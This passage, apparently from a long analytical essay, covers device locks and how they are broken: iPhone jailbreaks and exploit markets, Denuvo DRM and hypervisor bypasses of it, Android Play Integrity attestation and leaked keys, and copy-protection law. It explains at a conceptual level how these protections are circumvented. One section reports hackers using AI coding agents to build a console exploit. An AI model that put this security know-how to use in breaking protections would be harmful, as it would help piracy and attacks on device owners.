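| June 2026 | usbliter8, a boot ROM flaw | Some older chips that still ran the latest iOS |
| October 2026 | Calif's demonstrations | iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone Duo, with no tool for the public |

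A researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a mistake in how the boot ROM handles USB connections. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of phones, and Apple could not patch any of them. But the attacker needs the phone itself and a cable, has to repeat the attack after every restart, and does not get the Secure Enclave's keys. Apple's newest phones at the time already had corrected chips. The last vulnerable model, the iPhone X, can't run anything newer than iOS 16, and the flaw stopped mattering to most people as they replaced their phones.

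Almost seven years passed before a security group named Paradigm Shift published the next boot ROM exploit, usbliter8. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) reported that it affects chips that could still run Apple's latest system. A jailbreak also requires a tool that disables the later checks, which someone still has to build, but Apple can't patch the exploit on phones with those chips.

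Calif, a team of security researchers, has jailbroken current iPhones. At the Hexacon conference in Paris in October 2026, it showed an untethered jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, the first of its kind since iOS 9, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026). Later that month it jailbroke the new iPhone Duo on the day the phone went on sale. GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026) noted that Calif had not given users a tool. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) reported that Calif did not intend to release one and that Apple was closing the flaws in iOS 27.2.

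The update may not remove a jailbreak that is already in place. In early November, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) described a demonstration in which a jailbreak survived an update to iOS 27.2, even with Lockdown Mode on, an optional setting that disables risky features for people who fear targeted spyware. Surviving an update is different from breaking into a phone that already runs the new version. These demonstrations changed nothing for ordinary owners of new iPhones, because there was still no tool to download.

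### Why people keep exploits private

The flaws used in a jailbreak can also help spyware take over a stranger's phone, which makes them valuable. Publishing the jailbreak gives them away and lets Apple see what to fix. Zerodium, a broker that bought exploits for government customers, offered $1 million for a remote iPhone attack in 2015 and $2 million in 2019. By 2024 another buyer, Crowdfense, was offering between $5 million and $7 million. Apple competes for the same discoveries, and in October 2025 it raised its top reward to $2 million, with bonuses that can take the total above $5 million.

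Buyers offer the most for attacks that take over a phone remotely without the owner touching anything. A jailbreaker has an easier task, having the phone in hand and knowing its passcode, so most jailbreaks would sell for far less. But a flaw that gives control of the kernel is useful in both kinds of attack, and a hacker who finds one now has to turn down a large sum to publish it.

Buyers also pay for secrecy, since an exploit loses most of its value once Apple fixes the flaw. People who can break into the phone therefore mostly have better uses for their method than publishing it, so the lack of a public jailbreak is poor evidence that nobody can break in.

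Privately held exploits sometimes spread to other attackers. In March 2026 Google's security researchers described Coruna, a kit containing 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1. They had first seen parts of it used by a customer of a surveillance company, then by suspected Russian spies, and finally by criminals in China who were after money. Apple had already fixed the flaws in newer versions of iOS, so the victims were people who had not updated.

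The iPhone's lock works well against owners who want to install unapproved software, but less well against the governments and criminals that Apple says it is protecting them from, because those attackers can buy or steal a way in.

### Engineering, patches and lost motives

Apple's engineering has improved. Since 2018 its chips have attached a cryptographic check to many of the addresses that programs use, which makes it harder to divert a program to an attacker's code. The 2025 iPhones added memory tagging: the chip labels each block of memory and stops a program that uses the wrong label. The rising prices are consistent with these improvements, but they could also mean that governments want more spyware.

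The comparison with boot ROM flaws suggests that fast patching matters at least as much. Apple took nine days to fix the flaws behind JailbreakMe 3.0 and unc0ver 5.0, and owners who updated could not go back to the earlier version. Apple could not patch checkm8, a boot ROM flaw, and hobbyists kept producing jailbreaks for the affected phones for as long as those phones received new versions of iOS. Apple had improved the rest of the system in those years, but the phones could still be jailbroken because the flaw was at the root of trust.

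Apple may not always need an update to block a jailbreak. Martin (2026), in *Jailbreak iOS 27*, reported that a developer believed Apple had disabled a promising iOS 27 exploit from its own servers. If the developer is right, even an owner who avoids updates can lose a jailbreak method.

People also have less reason to jailbreak an iPhone than they once did. Early jailbreakers wanted apps, and later ones wanted features such as custom keyboards and quick access to settings, most of which Apple eventually added. Meanwhile, banking apps and other services began to reject jailbroken phones. Prado's *Breaking the console* makes a similar point about the PlayStation 4, whose owners lose access to Sony's online network if they jailbreak it.

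Authorized ways to install outside software probably explain less of why the iPhone's locks held. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores, and Apple did so in Europe in March 2024, years after public jailbreaks had become scarce. Apple still has to approve each app for basic security, so these stores don't satisfy someone who wants to change the system itself.

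The motive to jailbreak a console can return, though. Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028, and Barr (*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod*, 2026) thinks this led people to put much more effort into jailbreaking the PlayStation 5. A major jailbreak followed in 2026, and some players boasted of pirating thousands of games. Barr adds that the vast majority of players don't have the time or patience to jailbreak anything. But a few angry, skilled people can still jailbreak a console for everyone else, so a maker can't rely on most of its customers being content.

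### AI systems that find flaws

The Nintendo Switch 2 went about 16 months without a public jailbreak. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that hackers produced one in October 2026 with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They started from SmileBASIC, a programming app that is no longer on sale, and at first they could do little outside it.

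They got further within days. Haddick (2026), in *Hackers Begin Dumping Nintendo Switch 2 Games As Expanded Exploit Breaks Console*, explained that hackers already knew a way into the console's file system but had found no use for it. Language models helped them find a series of actions that overloaded the system and exposed parts of its memory. They could then copy the console's system software and games to a PC. Owners have to repeat the attack after each shutdown, and Haddick expected Nintendo to patch it quickly.

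Nintendo had prepared for fault injection. A commenter in crtasm's thread said that the Switch 2's security processors use paired cores that run the same instructions, so that the chip can stop if a glitch affects only one of them. The hackers avoided this defence by finding a weakness in the software.

Less detail is available about the iPhone. WinFuture filed its report on Calif's jailbreak under AI, among other subjects, and wrote that the researchers had used a "special helper". This suggests that AI helped, but how much is unclear.

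Makers can use the same tools. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, to selected organisations, so they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but no clear practical gain in finding them. If that pattern holds, it favours attackers in the short run. A company has to find its flaws before it can fix them, whereas the Switch 2 hackers already had a promising weakness and needed help turning it into an attack.

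The maker's advantage is that it can search its code before anyone else sees it, and can patch any flaws it finds later in apps, kernels and hypervisors. But it cannot patch the boot ROM of a device that someone has already bought. The best defence for a boot ROM is to keep the code very small and check it exhaustively before manufacture, as Microsoft did with the Xbox One.

Finding flaws faster could also change what people do with exploits. A hacker who needs a year to find a flaw in the iPhone has good reason to sell it or save it, but one who can find another next month gives up much less by publishing it. Public jailbreaks for new iPhones might then return, at least for the few days until Apple's next update.

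## Denuvo: locking games on an open PC

PC game publishers have far less control over the machine than Microsoft had over the Xbox One, because the player controls the operating system. Publishers have still protected hundreds of PC games since 2014 with Denuvo Anti-Tamper, a software lock from an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto.

Publishers pay Denuvo to delay cracking, and they don't expect the lock to last forever. A heavily marketed game earns most of its money around its release, and once someone has removed the lock, the cracked copy spreads as easily as a copied film.

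### How Denuvo ties a game to one PC

Irdeto's *Video Game Anti-Piracy*, an undated product page, describes how Denuvo ties a game to a PC. Denuvo first confirms with the shop, such as Steam, that the player owns the game. It then issues a token tied to the hardware of the player's PC. The game runs only on a machine that matches the token, so it won't start if the player copies the game and token to a friend's PC.

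The player's own PC compares the token with the hardware, so a cracker can try to find the instructions that do this and change them. Denuvo defends against this by making them hard to find. After the studio has finished the game, an extra step rewrites parts of the compiled program and merges the checks into the game's own code. Some of the code then runs on a virtual machine, in this case an imitation processor with its own instructions. The cracker must work out what those instructions do before they can read the code that uses them. In *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать*, a Russian explainer from July 2026, Antipov notes that a cracker who has taken one mechanism apart still faces hundreds of other checks and false trails.

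All of this runs as an ordinary application. Denuvo installs no driver and has no more power over the PC than the game itself.

Denuvo's protection can also inconvenience honest players. A change to the PC can require a new token, and Denuvo often limits how many a player may obtain. According to Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone*, Linux users playing *Pragmata* hit a five-machine limit because Denuvo counted new versions of their compatibility software as new machines. Exceeding such a limit can lock a player out for 24 hours.

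Players also blame Denuvo for making games stutter. Ullmann (2026), in *Performance-aware anti-piracy integration*, argues that the effect depends on when and where the protected functions run. Ullmann manages the product at Irdeto and so has an interest in the answer, but the claim is plausible. It also means a studio can slow its game by protecting the wrong functions, and studios usually add Denuvo when they are rushing to finish.

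### From one month to several years

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* divides Denuvo's record into periods. The times are approximate, and they varied considerably from game to game.

| Period | How long the protection lasted |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | About a month |
| From the 2016 version | About a year and a half before crackers caught up |
| 2017 | Often a day or less |
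| 2018 | Weeks or months, after Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation |
| 2019 | Crackers fully defeated the 2018 protection |
| 2020 to late 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked, and the others lasted well past their release |

In October 2017, Schneier noted in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* how quickly Denuvo's protection was being cracked. In July 2018, Techdirt reported in *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* that someone calling himself Voksi had cracked the newest version and done much of the earlier cracking, largely out of a personal grudge. Denuvo then worked with the Bulgarian police, who identified Voksi as a 21-year-old man and seized his computer. TechPowerUp reported that he promised to give up piracy.

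The long quiet period after 2019 was also due to how few people were cracking Denuvo. Apparently only two, Empress and later voices38, were working on new versions. Few people have the necessary skill, and fewer want to spend months of unpaid time on a single game. Denuvo therefore held up for years without special hardware, mainly because cracking it was tedious and had to be repeated for each game.

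Irdeto's own figures are hard to use. On its product page, the company gives an average of 180 crack-free days in one place and "365+ days" in another, without explaining the difference or how it counts games that nobody has cracked.

### What a delay is worth

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much money publishers lose when someone cracks Denuvo early. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that he studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He used player counts and user reviews in place of sales figures.

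Comparing protected games with unprotected ones would be misleading if publishers bought protection mainly for the games they expected to sell best. Volckmann avoided this by comparing Denuvo games with one another, using what he called "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked" in a passage quoted by TweakTown. Crackers broke the protection on some games within days and on others after months. If the timing was unrelated to how well a game was selling, a cracked game should have sold about as well as a still-protected game of the same age, apart from the effect of piracy.

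Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 per cent of its revenue, while a crack after six weeks cost about 5 per cent. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, six weeks of protection would therefore be worth about $7.5 million. Slashdot puts the overall average loss at 19 per cent, whereas heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent over the first twelve weeks. A crack after twelve weeks made almost no difference to revenue, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove Denuvo at little cost and might win back customers who dislike it.

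The timing of cracks isn't entirely random, though. When only one or two people can crack new games, they may start with the most popular ones, whose sales may fall at a different rate from those of other games. The study also can't measure how many people refuse to buy any game with Denuvo, because every game in the sample had it. The study is good evidence that an early crack is expensive for the publisher, but weaker evidence that Denuvo earns back its price.

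Some publishers already do what Volckmann recommends. Capcom, for example, removed Denuvo from *Resident Evil Village* some time after release. Removal is easy because the studio only has to rebuild the game without it. It may also save money, since some contracts reportedly include monthly fees or a charge for each activation.

A reader of Schneier's 2017 post argued that a lock that lasts only a day would be worse than useless, because the licence fee, the support costs and the annoyance to customers would probably outweigh one day's extra sales.

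### A layer beneath Windows

In December 2025, a group called MKDev published and documented a way to run *Persona 5 Royal* without taking Denuvo's code apart. The method uses a hypervisor, which runs beneath Windows and has more control over the computer than Windows does.

Denuvo checks the hardware by running instructions that make the processor return details of the machine. With the bypass installed, Windows runs on top of the pirates' hypervisor, which intercepts those instructions and returns the details of an authorised PC instead. Denuvo's checks still work as designed, but they pass because the information is false. Altered disc drives had defeated the Xbox 360's checks in much the same way.

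Denuvo's obfuscation gave little protection against the hypervisor bypass because it hid what happened inside the game, while the bypass changed what reached the game from outside. Instead of spending months untangling each new release, pirates could adapt the hypervisor to it, often in hours. This moved Denuvo much closer to "break once, run everywhere".

The user first has to turn off some of Windows' protections. One is driver signature enforcement, which blocks low-level software that lacks an approved signature, including the pirates' hypervisor. Another uses Windows' own hypervisor to protect the kernel from tampering, and it has to be off while the bypass runs. Early versions of the bypass also required turning off Secure Boot. By late April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* reported that Secure Boot could stay on and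 that users could restore driver signature enforcement after starting the game.

These are serious risks to take for a free game. Anyone who finds a flaw in the pirates' hypervisor could gain complete control of the PC at a level that security software can't monitor. An administrator of the forum where the groups release their work warns in TorrentFreak's March 2026 report, *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*, that even users who trust the bypass makers face this risk. FitGirl, who compresses and republishes pirated games, at first refused to carry the bypasses but agreed once users could keep Secure Boot on. As of the end of March, nobody had reported a major attack through a bypass.

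### Bypassed before release

The bypasses soon eliminated the delay that publishers were paying for. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* running within hours of its release in early 2026, and *Crimson Desert* on the day it came out. The bypass for *Pragmata* appeared before the game did, by two days according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* and by one according to DSOGaming. A *Mega Man* collection was one of the few releases to hold out longer, and it took the group DenuvOwO a few days to bypass, according to TechSpot.

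In late April, the CrackWatch forum had no unbroken Denuvo games left on its list except virtual-reality titles. The claim comes from the pirates and covers only single-player games, since a server can still shut unauthorised players out of an online match. Many of the games on the list were years old, and Volckmann estimates that their publishers had little left to lose. Bypasses of new games matter much more commercially.

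Most of these games had only been bypassed, although headlines often described them all as "cracked". A crack changes the game's program to remove or disable Denuvo, and the cracked game runs on an ordinary PC with its security features on. A bypass leaves Denuvo in place and works only while the hypervisor is running. It can therefore stop working if Denuvo changes its checks in a later version of the game, but such changes don't affect a copy that is already cracked.

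Full cracks still take skilled work, but they have been arriving faster. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End* reported that voices38 fully cracked *Resident Evil Requiem* in just over a month. In September 2026, voices38 released five cracks in one day. If full cracks typically took a month, Denuvo would still prevent them for part of the launch period, but players willing to use a bypass would not have to wait.

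### Irdeto turns to servers and courts

Irdeto told TorrentFreak at the end of March that it was preparing stronger versions of Denuvo for the affected games. It ruled out putting the software beneath Windows to compete with the pirates' hypervisor. That leaves indirect methods, such as looking for signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor or checking whether certain instructions take suspiciously long. HotHardware warned that these fixes could inconvenience legitimate players.

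The clearest reported change is an online check. In late April, a bypass developer called Andreh noticed that tokens for *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns* now expired after 14 days. The game must then get a new token from Denuvo's servers before it will start. Previously, a player could often stay offline for months as long as the PC didn't change.

Notebookcheck predicted that this would have no effect on pirates. Tom's Hardware argued more convincingly that it would, because a hypervisor can falsify what a PC reports about itself but can't produce a reply that has to come from Denuvo's server. Someone could still remove the check with a full crack, but that takes much longer. Honest players can lose access to a single-player game if they travel without an internet connection or if the servers fail. The reports seem to go back to Andreh's discovery and name games from only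 one publisher, 2K, so they don't show that Irdeto has adopted the check everywhere.

There is no sign that Denuvo requires Secure Boot or a TPM, as the makers of online shooters do. On its product page, Irdeto lists neither as a requirement and promises support for Windows 10 and Linux, including Valve's handheld Steam Deck. A strict requirement would exclude some customers on those systems. Secure Boot alone would also achieve little, because the later bypasses work with it on. Denuvo's server might be able to use a signed TPM report to detect that Windows had started with other protections off, but some paying customers turn those off too.

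Irdeto has also pursued the people who make the cracks. On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games. Van der Sar believes this is the company's first such suit in the United States (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). Denuvo does not know who voices38 is, but it has linked a Reddit account, a Discord identity and seven Steam profiles to the name. Crackers usually have to buy a game to crack it, so the Steam accounts could lead to payment details.

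The first group to stop was DenuvOwO, which Denuvo had not sued. It had disbanded by 27 September, after releasing bypasses for more than 60 games. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a member had mentioned legal action as a concern. So few people can do this work that frightening off one group could slow new releases for a while. But Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, cites a forum user who thought every release included the bypass's source code, which would make it fairly easy for someone else to continue. MKDev's documentation has also been public since December 2025.

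## Android attestation: refusing service to modified phones

Once Denuvo's tokens began to expire after 14 days, some players needed a server's permission to keep playing games they had bought. Android apps have relied on this kind of permission for years. Many Android phones, unlike iPhones, let their owners unlock the bootloader and install another operating system. A modified phone still makes calls, browses the web and runs most apps, but a bank may refuse to make payments from it, and a game company may refuse to connect it to other players. Google's Play Integrity API tests the phone, and each company decides what to do with the result.

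### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a banking app to send €200 to a friend. If the bank follows Google's *Make a standard API request*, the check works like this:

1. The app computes a fingerprint of the payment request, including the amount and the recipient, and asks Google's Play software on the phone for an integrity token.
2. The Play software collects evidence about the phone, the app and the customer's Play account, and sends it to Google's servers. (To save time, it may reuse some evidence from an earlier check.)
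3. Google returns a signed and encrypted token that contains its verdict and the fingerprint.
4. The app passes the token to the bank's server along with the payment request.
5. The bank's server sends the token to Google, which decrypts it and returns the verdict in readable form.
6. The bank's server confirms that the token is recent and that the fingerprint matches the payment, then decides whether to pay.

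The hardest evidence to fake comes from an attestation key in the phone's secure hardware, usually its trusted execution environment. The hardware uses this key to sign a certificate that records how the phone started, including whether the bootloader was locked. Another certificate authenticates the attestation key, and the chain continues up to a root certificate from Google. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers who check the chain themselves to verify every signature and look up each certificate on a public revocation list. They should do this on a server, because a modified phone could falsify the result. Play Integrity does these checks for the bank.

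The bank's server then reads up to three labels. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the current requirements:

| Verdict | What it requires on Android 13 or later |
| --- | --- |
| Basic | A physical Android device with an attestation key that Google vouches for. The bootloader may be unlocked and the system modified. |
| Device | A phone of a type Google has certified, with hardware proof that the bootloader is locked and that the phone runs the certified manufacturer's system. |
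| Strong | Everything the device verdict requires, plus a security update within the last year. |

The bank sees only the device verdict unless it opts in to the others. A phone loses that verdict when its owner unlocks the bootloader. Locking the bootloader again after installing a different system doesn't restore the verdict, because that system doesn't come from a certified manufacturer.

According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, a phone running Android 12 or earlier, unlike one running a later version, can get the strong verdict without a recent security update.

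### What was wrong with SafetyNet

Google's earlier service, SafetyNet, also gave apps a signed report, and companies soon used it to exclude people. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites a 2017 news report that Google was letting developers withhold their apps from phones that failed SafetyNet's test, with Netflix as the first example.

But SafetyNet originally gathered its evidence with software running inside the phone's operating system, so an owner with full control of that system could hide the changes. *Vronicle* (2021) describes how people did this with Magisk, a tool for modifying phones, until Google added checks that used TrustZone.

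App developers weakened SafetyNet further by using it incorrectly. *SafetyNOT* (Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi, 2021) examined 163,773 apps and found 62 that tried to use it, none of them fully correctly. More than half checked the result inside the app, where an attacker could rewrite the check. In 21 apps, a failed check changed what the app did, and the researchers bypassed the check in 16 of those. Play Integrity makes checking the result inside the app harder, because the app can't read the encrypted token and has to pass it to a server.

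Google announced SafetyNet's retirement in 2022 and shut it down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Shortly before the shutdown, Elliott (2024) announced in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* that Play Integrity would use hardware evidence for its verdicts on devices running Android 13 or later. The change reached all apps in May 2025. Google estimated that it would affect about 0.4 per cent of device verdicts but reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5 per cent, because many phones had gone a year without an update.

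### Most apps don't check

In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) searched 125,421 Android apps for references to Play Integrity or SafetyNet and found none in about 90 per cent. Of the 12,847 apps with "bank" in their internal names, only 321, or 2.5 per cent, referred to Play Integrity. Another 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down three months before the researchers collected the apps. Among games, 95 per cent referred to neither.

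These figures count apps rather than customers, so a tiny local bank counts as much as a national one. Popular apps used Play Integrity more often, but only about 9 per cent of those with at least a million downloads did. Some of these apps may never refuse anyone, because an app can contain the code without acting on the verdict. In about a third of the apps with Play Integrity code, all of that code came from outside libraries, such as Google's sign-in software.

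Some apps check for signs of modification without using Google's Play Integrity. About half of the banking apps that didn't call Play Integrity contained code for their own checks. The owner of a modified phone can therefore expect trouble with some apps, but most will probably work.

### Leaked attestation keys

A modified phone can pass the hardware check if its owner obtains another phone's attestation key. For years manufacturers installed these keys at the factory and gave each batch of phones the same key so that companies couldn't use it to track individuals. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that the keys came in files called keyboxes. Manufacturers were supposed to encrypt each file so that only the intended phone could use it, but some shipped unencrypted files meant for testing. Anyone who extracted such a file could copy the key to other phones, whose reports then looked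 genuine.

Hobbyists share these keys and some people sell them. Google searches for them on social media and in attestation data, and usually revokes a leaked key within several days of finding it. A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, reports that traded keys commonly last from a few days to a couple of weeks. It also reports that many sellers offer keys that Google has already revoked or will soon revoke.

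When Google revokes a key, the change can take effect at the next check, whereas the Blu-ray companies had to wait for new discs. Revocation also affects every honest owner whose phone shares the key, so Google considers how many phones it would affect and sometimes delays it.

Google is replacing factory keys with short-lived certificates that it issues to each phone over the internet. This leaves no factory file to leak, and Google can revoke a single phone. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. In February 2026 Google began moving phones that use it to a new root certificate, and it completed the switch on 10 April. According to Bayton, a site about managing Android devices, any service that checks certificates itself and was not updated by then now rejects most modern Android phones. Older phones keep their factory keys, so leaks will matter until people replace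 those phones.

It is unclear how much criminals gain from the leaks. A-SIT Plus thinks the keys mostly help people who modify their own phones, because a large fraud campaign would need a steady supply of fresh keys and phishing is cheaper. But *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026), by the security company Licel, claims that fraudsters use leaked keys to pass online identity checks, and that Licel spots such keys two months early on average. Licel sells this information, so it benefits if the threat looks serious. Both companies could still be right, since a key that thousands of hobbyists share is easier to notice than one that a gang keeps to itself.

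Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* warns that fraudsters commonly obtain valid verdicts on real phones and pass them to bots running elsewhere. They don't need a leaked key to do this. A company can ask Google how often its app has requested tokens on a phone in the past hour, which exposes heavy use but misses fraudsters who space out their requests.

### What companies gain from the check

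Google defends attestation by saying that a company needs to know whether it is dealing with its own app on a real phone or with a bot or an altered copy. Elliott and Lynch (2025), in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, write that apps using Play Integrity features have 80 per cent less unauthorised usage on average than other apps. They name Uber, TikTok and Stripe among the companies that use Play Integrity.

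The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the check causes. Companies that adopt it probably take other precautions too, and MacDonald and Herwig found that banking apps that call Play Integrity are more likely to have other defences. Unauthorised usage can also include things that aren't fraud against customers, such as playing a paid game without buying it.

Google advises companies not to rely on the check alone and, where possible, to set limits or ask for further verification instead of turning a customer away. Some companies do choose a mild rule. According to *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings*, the makers of the location-based game Ingress decided in 2025 to check for the basic verdict, which a modified phone can pass, even though they use the service to catch bots and cheaters. Streaming services can reduce picture quality instead of refusing to play, and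 Android Police describes phones that lost high-definition video after losing Widevine's highest security level.

### GrapheneOS's objection

GrapheneOS is a security-focused version of Android that people install mainly on Google's Pixel phones. After installing it, they can lock the bootloader again, and the phone then verifies GrapheneOS at each start as it would Google's system. But Google hasn't certified GrapheneOS, so the phone gets only the basic verdict. A bank that requires the device verdict will reject this phone but accept a certified one that hasn't had a security update for years.

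GrapheneOS proposes that apps read the hardware certificates directly, which it says lets them support alternative operating systems and still check how recently the owner has updated the phone. An app can also store a particular phone's key and require the same key later, which makes a key leaked from another phone useless.

The proposal is technically sound, and it would let a bank accept GrapheneOS without accepting every modified phone. But the bank would have to decide which systems to trust and keep the list of them up to date. Google already does that work, so a bank with few GrapheneOS customers has little reason to do it itself.

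The GrapheneOS project argued with several companies in 2026. In June it urged Volkswagen owners to leave one-star reviews after GrapheneOS users lost remote access to their cars (Antipov, 2026, *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту*). In August some users had trouble logging in to the online bank Revolut, which cited security. The project replied that Revolut's app still supported Android 9, which dates from 2018 (Horne, 2026, *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*).

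*Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects customers' reports that, from October, the Dutch bank ASN's app intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment service, on uncertified systems. The article's Chinese version, *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), describes letters that customers received and posted. The bank argued that it couldn't guarantee safe payments because alternative systems bypass or replace Android's built-in protections. Wero's operator added that hardware attestation shows where a phone keeps a key but not whether its operating system is intact.

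The operator's claim is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation, which describes attestation as a report of the phone's state at startup. Customers also reported that they could make Wero payments on GrapheneOS through two other banks, Triodos and N26. If they are right, Wero can work without the restriction.

Google has a commercial interest in these decisions. A certified phone must ship with Google's Play Protect software, so a rival system that leaves it out can't get the device verdict, however secure it is. GrapheneOS says Google designed the checks to exclude competitors. It particularly objects that Google Wallet won't make contactless payments on GrapheneOS. Keverenge (2026) reported in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that about 35 per cent of GrapheneOS users are in North America, where they have the fewest alternatives to Wallet.

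*GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the project said in November it wanted to talk to the US Justice Department. The checks make it harder for people to leave Google's version of Android, but none of this proves that Google set out to exclude rivals. Banks have their own reasons to prefer a short list of familiar systems.

### Government apps

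*Google's Play Integrity Is Locking Privacy-Focused Android Users Out of Cars, Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that users of GrapheneOS and LineageOS, another alternative system, were also being shut out of government identity apps. These users can change banks, but they usually have only one government that can issue their identity documents. The design of Germany's digital identity wallet includes a Play Integrity check.

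This is still unusual. MacDonald and Herwig found references to Play Integrity in only 16 of 814 government apps, most of them American. But if a government requires the device verdict for an app that people must have, Google's certification becomes a condition of using a public service on an Android phone.

### Websites and unverified developers

Someone whose banking app won't run can often use the bank's website instead. In 2023 Google engineers proposed extending attestation to the web. Under their plan, Web Environment Integrity, a website could request a signed verdict on the visitor's device and browser. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots and fake advertising views, and considered having browsers randomly withhold some verdicts so that websites couldn't depend on them.

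Mozilla and other browser makers objected that websites would use the verdicts to block unapproved browsers and systems, as Schoen had feared twenty years earlier. Google dropped the proposal that November in favour of a narrower one for web content shown inside Android apps.

In August 2025 Google also announced that certified phones would stop installing apps from developers who had not verified their identity with the company. It planned to begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026. Google said the rule would reduce malware from outside its store, and after protests it promised experienced users a way to install apps from unverified developers.

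Unlike attestation, this rule can block a program that never contacts a server. An owner can avoid it by installing an uncertified system, but then loses the device verdict and any services that require it. Rudra reported that GrapheneOS expects Google to start locking Pixel bootloaders too. If Google does, owners could no longer avoid the rule this way on the phones that GrapheneOS depends on most.

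### Programs that need no server

A bank's refusal to serve modified phones works because their owners want something that only a server can provide, as with console bans and anti-cheat checks on PCs. Altering the banking app to show a different balance doesn't make the bank send money. The bank can also tighten its rules overnight without changing any of the phones already sold.

But the owner can keep a cheap certified phone for banking and install whatever they like on another. That costs money but takes no skill, and the bank has no reason to object.

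Elliott and Lynch suggest that companies check a phone's integrity when a user generates AI content. This can work if the app sends the request to a model on the company's own servers. But a downloaded open-weight model can run offline on the user's own machine, where no company can refuse the request.

A government could try to extend this leverage by making banks refuse service to any phone with a forbidden model on it. Play Integrity already has a limited feature of this kind, which can report to a bank whether Google's malware scanner has found dangerous apps on the phone. But the owner could run the model on a computer they never use for banking.

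## Laws that require locks or forbid breaking them

A bank's refusal does not affect a program that runs offline, but a law can apply to the people who make, sell or alter the machine. Lawmakers have tried both mandates and anti-circumvention laws. A mandate requires every device of a certain type to contain a lock. An anti-circumvention law lets companies decide whether to fit a lock, but forbids other people to bypass it or supply tools that do. The American film and music industries asked for both. They won only a few narrow mandates, but the United States has had an anti-circumvention law since 1998 and has used trade agreements to spread similar laws abroad.

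### The Audio Home Recording Act

In the 1980s, electronics companies developed recorders that could copy music digitally. Unlike cassette copies, which sound worse with each generation, digital copies sound the same as the original. Record companies feared that one purchased disc could lead to an endless chain of copies, and electronics companies wanted to sell recorders without being sued.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was a compromise. Digital music recorders had to contain the Serial Copy Management System, which let people copy an original as often as they liked but blocked copies of copies. Manufacturers also had to pay royalties. In return, consumers could not be sued for copying music for private use.

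The Act did not cover computers, because it applied only to machines whose recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying music. This exclusion became important in 1998, when Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music copied from a PC. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued because the Rio lacked the required system and Diamond paid no royalties.

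The trial judge worried that any recorder could escape the Act if its music passed through a computer first. O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, replied for the appeals court that this might be true, but that Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose. The copy controls the Act required would also have achieved little on the Rio, because MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes. A compliant recorder would have copied them anyway and marked the copies as originals.

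The Act remained in force, but it regulated a kind of machine that mattered less and less as people began copying music on computers.

### The Hollings bill

In 2002 Senator Fritz Hollings proposed a mandate that did include computers. Disney and News Corporation wanted the government to step in if technology companies would not agree on copy protection, and the main film and music trade associations supported his bill. At a hearing that February (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Content in a Digital Age*, 2006), Hollings said that 80 per cent of Americans could get broadband but only 10 to 12 per cent took it. He blamed a lack of good films and programmes online, which studios were withholding for fear of piracy.

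He also pointed out that Congress had regulated the design of electronics before. A 1962 law required manufacturers to make televisions that could receive all the broadcast channels, and a 1998 law required analogue video recorders to respond to Macrovision, a copy-protection signal. But each law covered a single kind of appliance, and the industry had already agreed on Macrovision.

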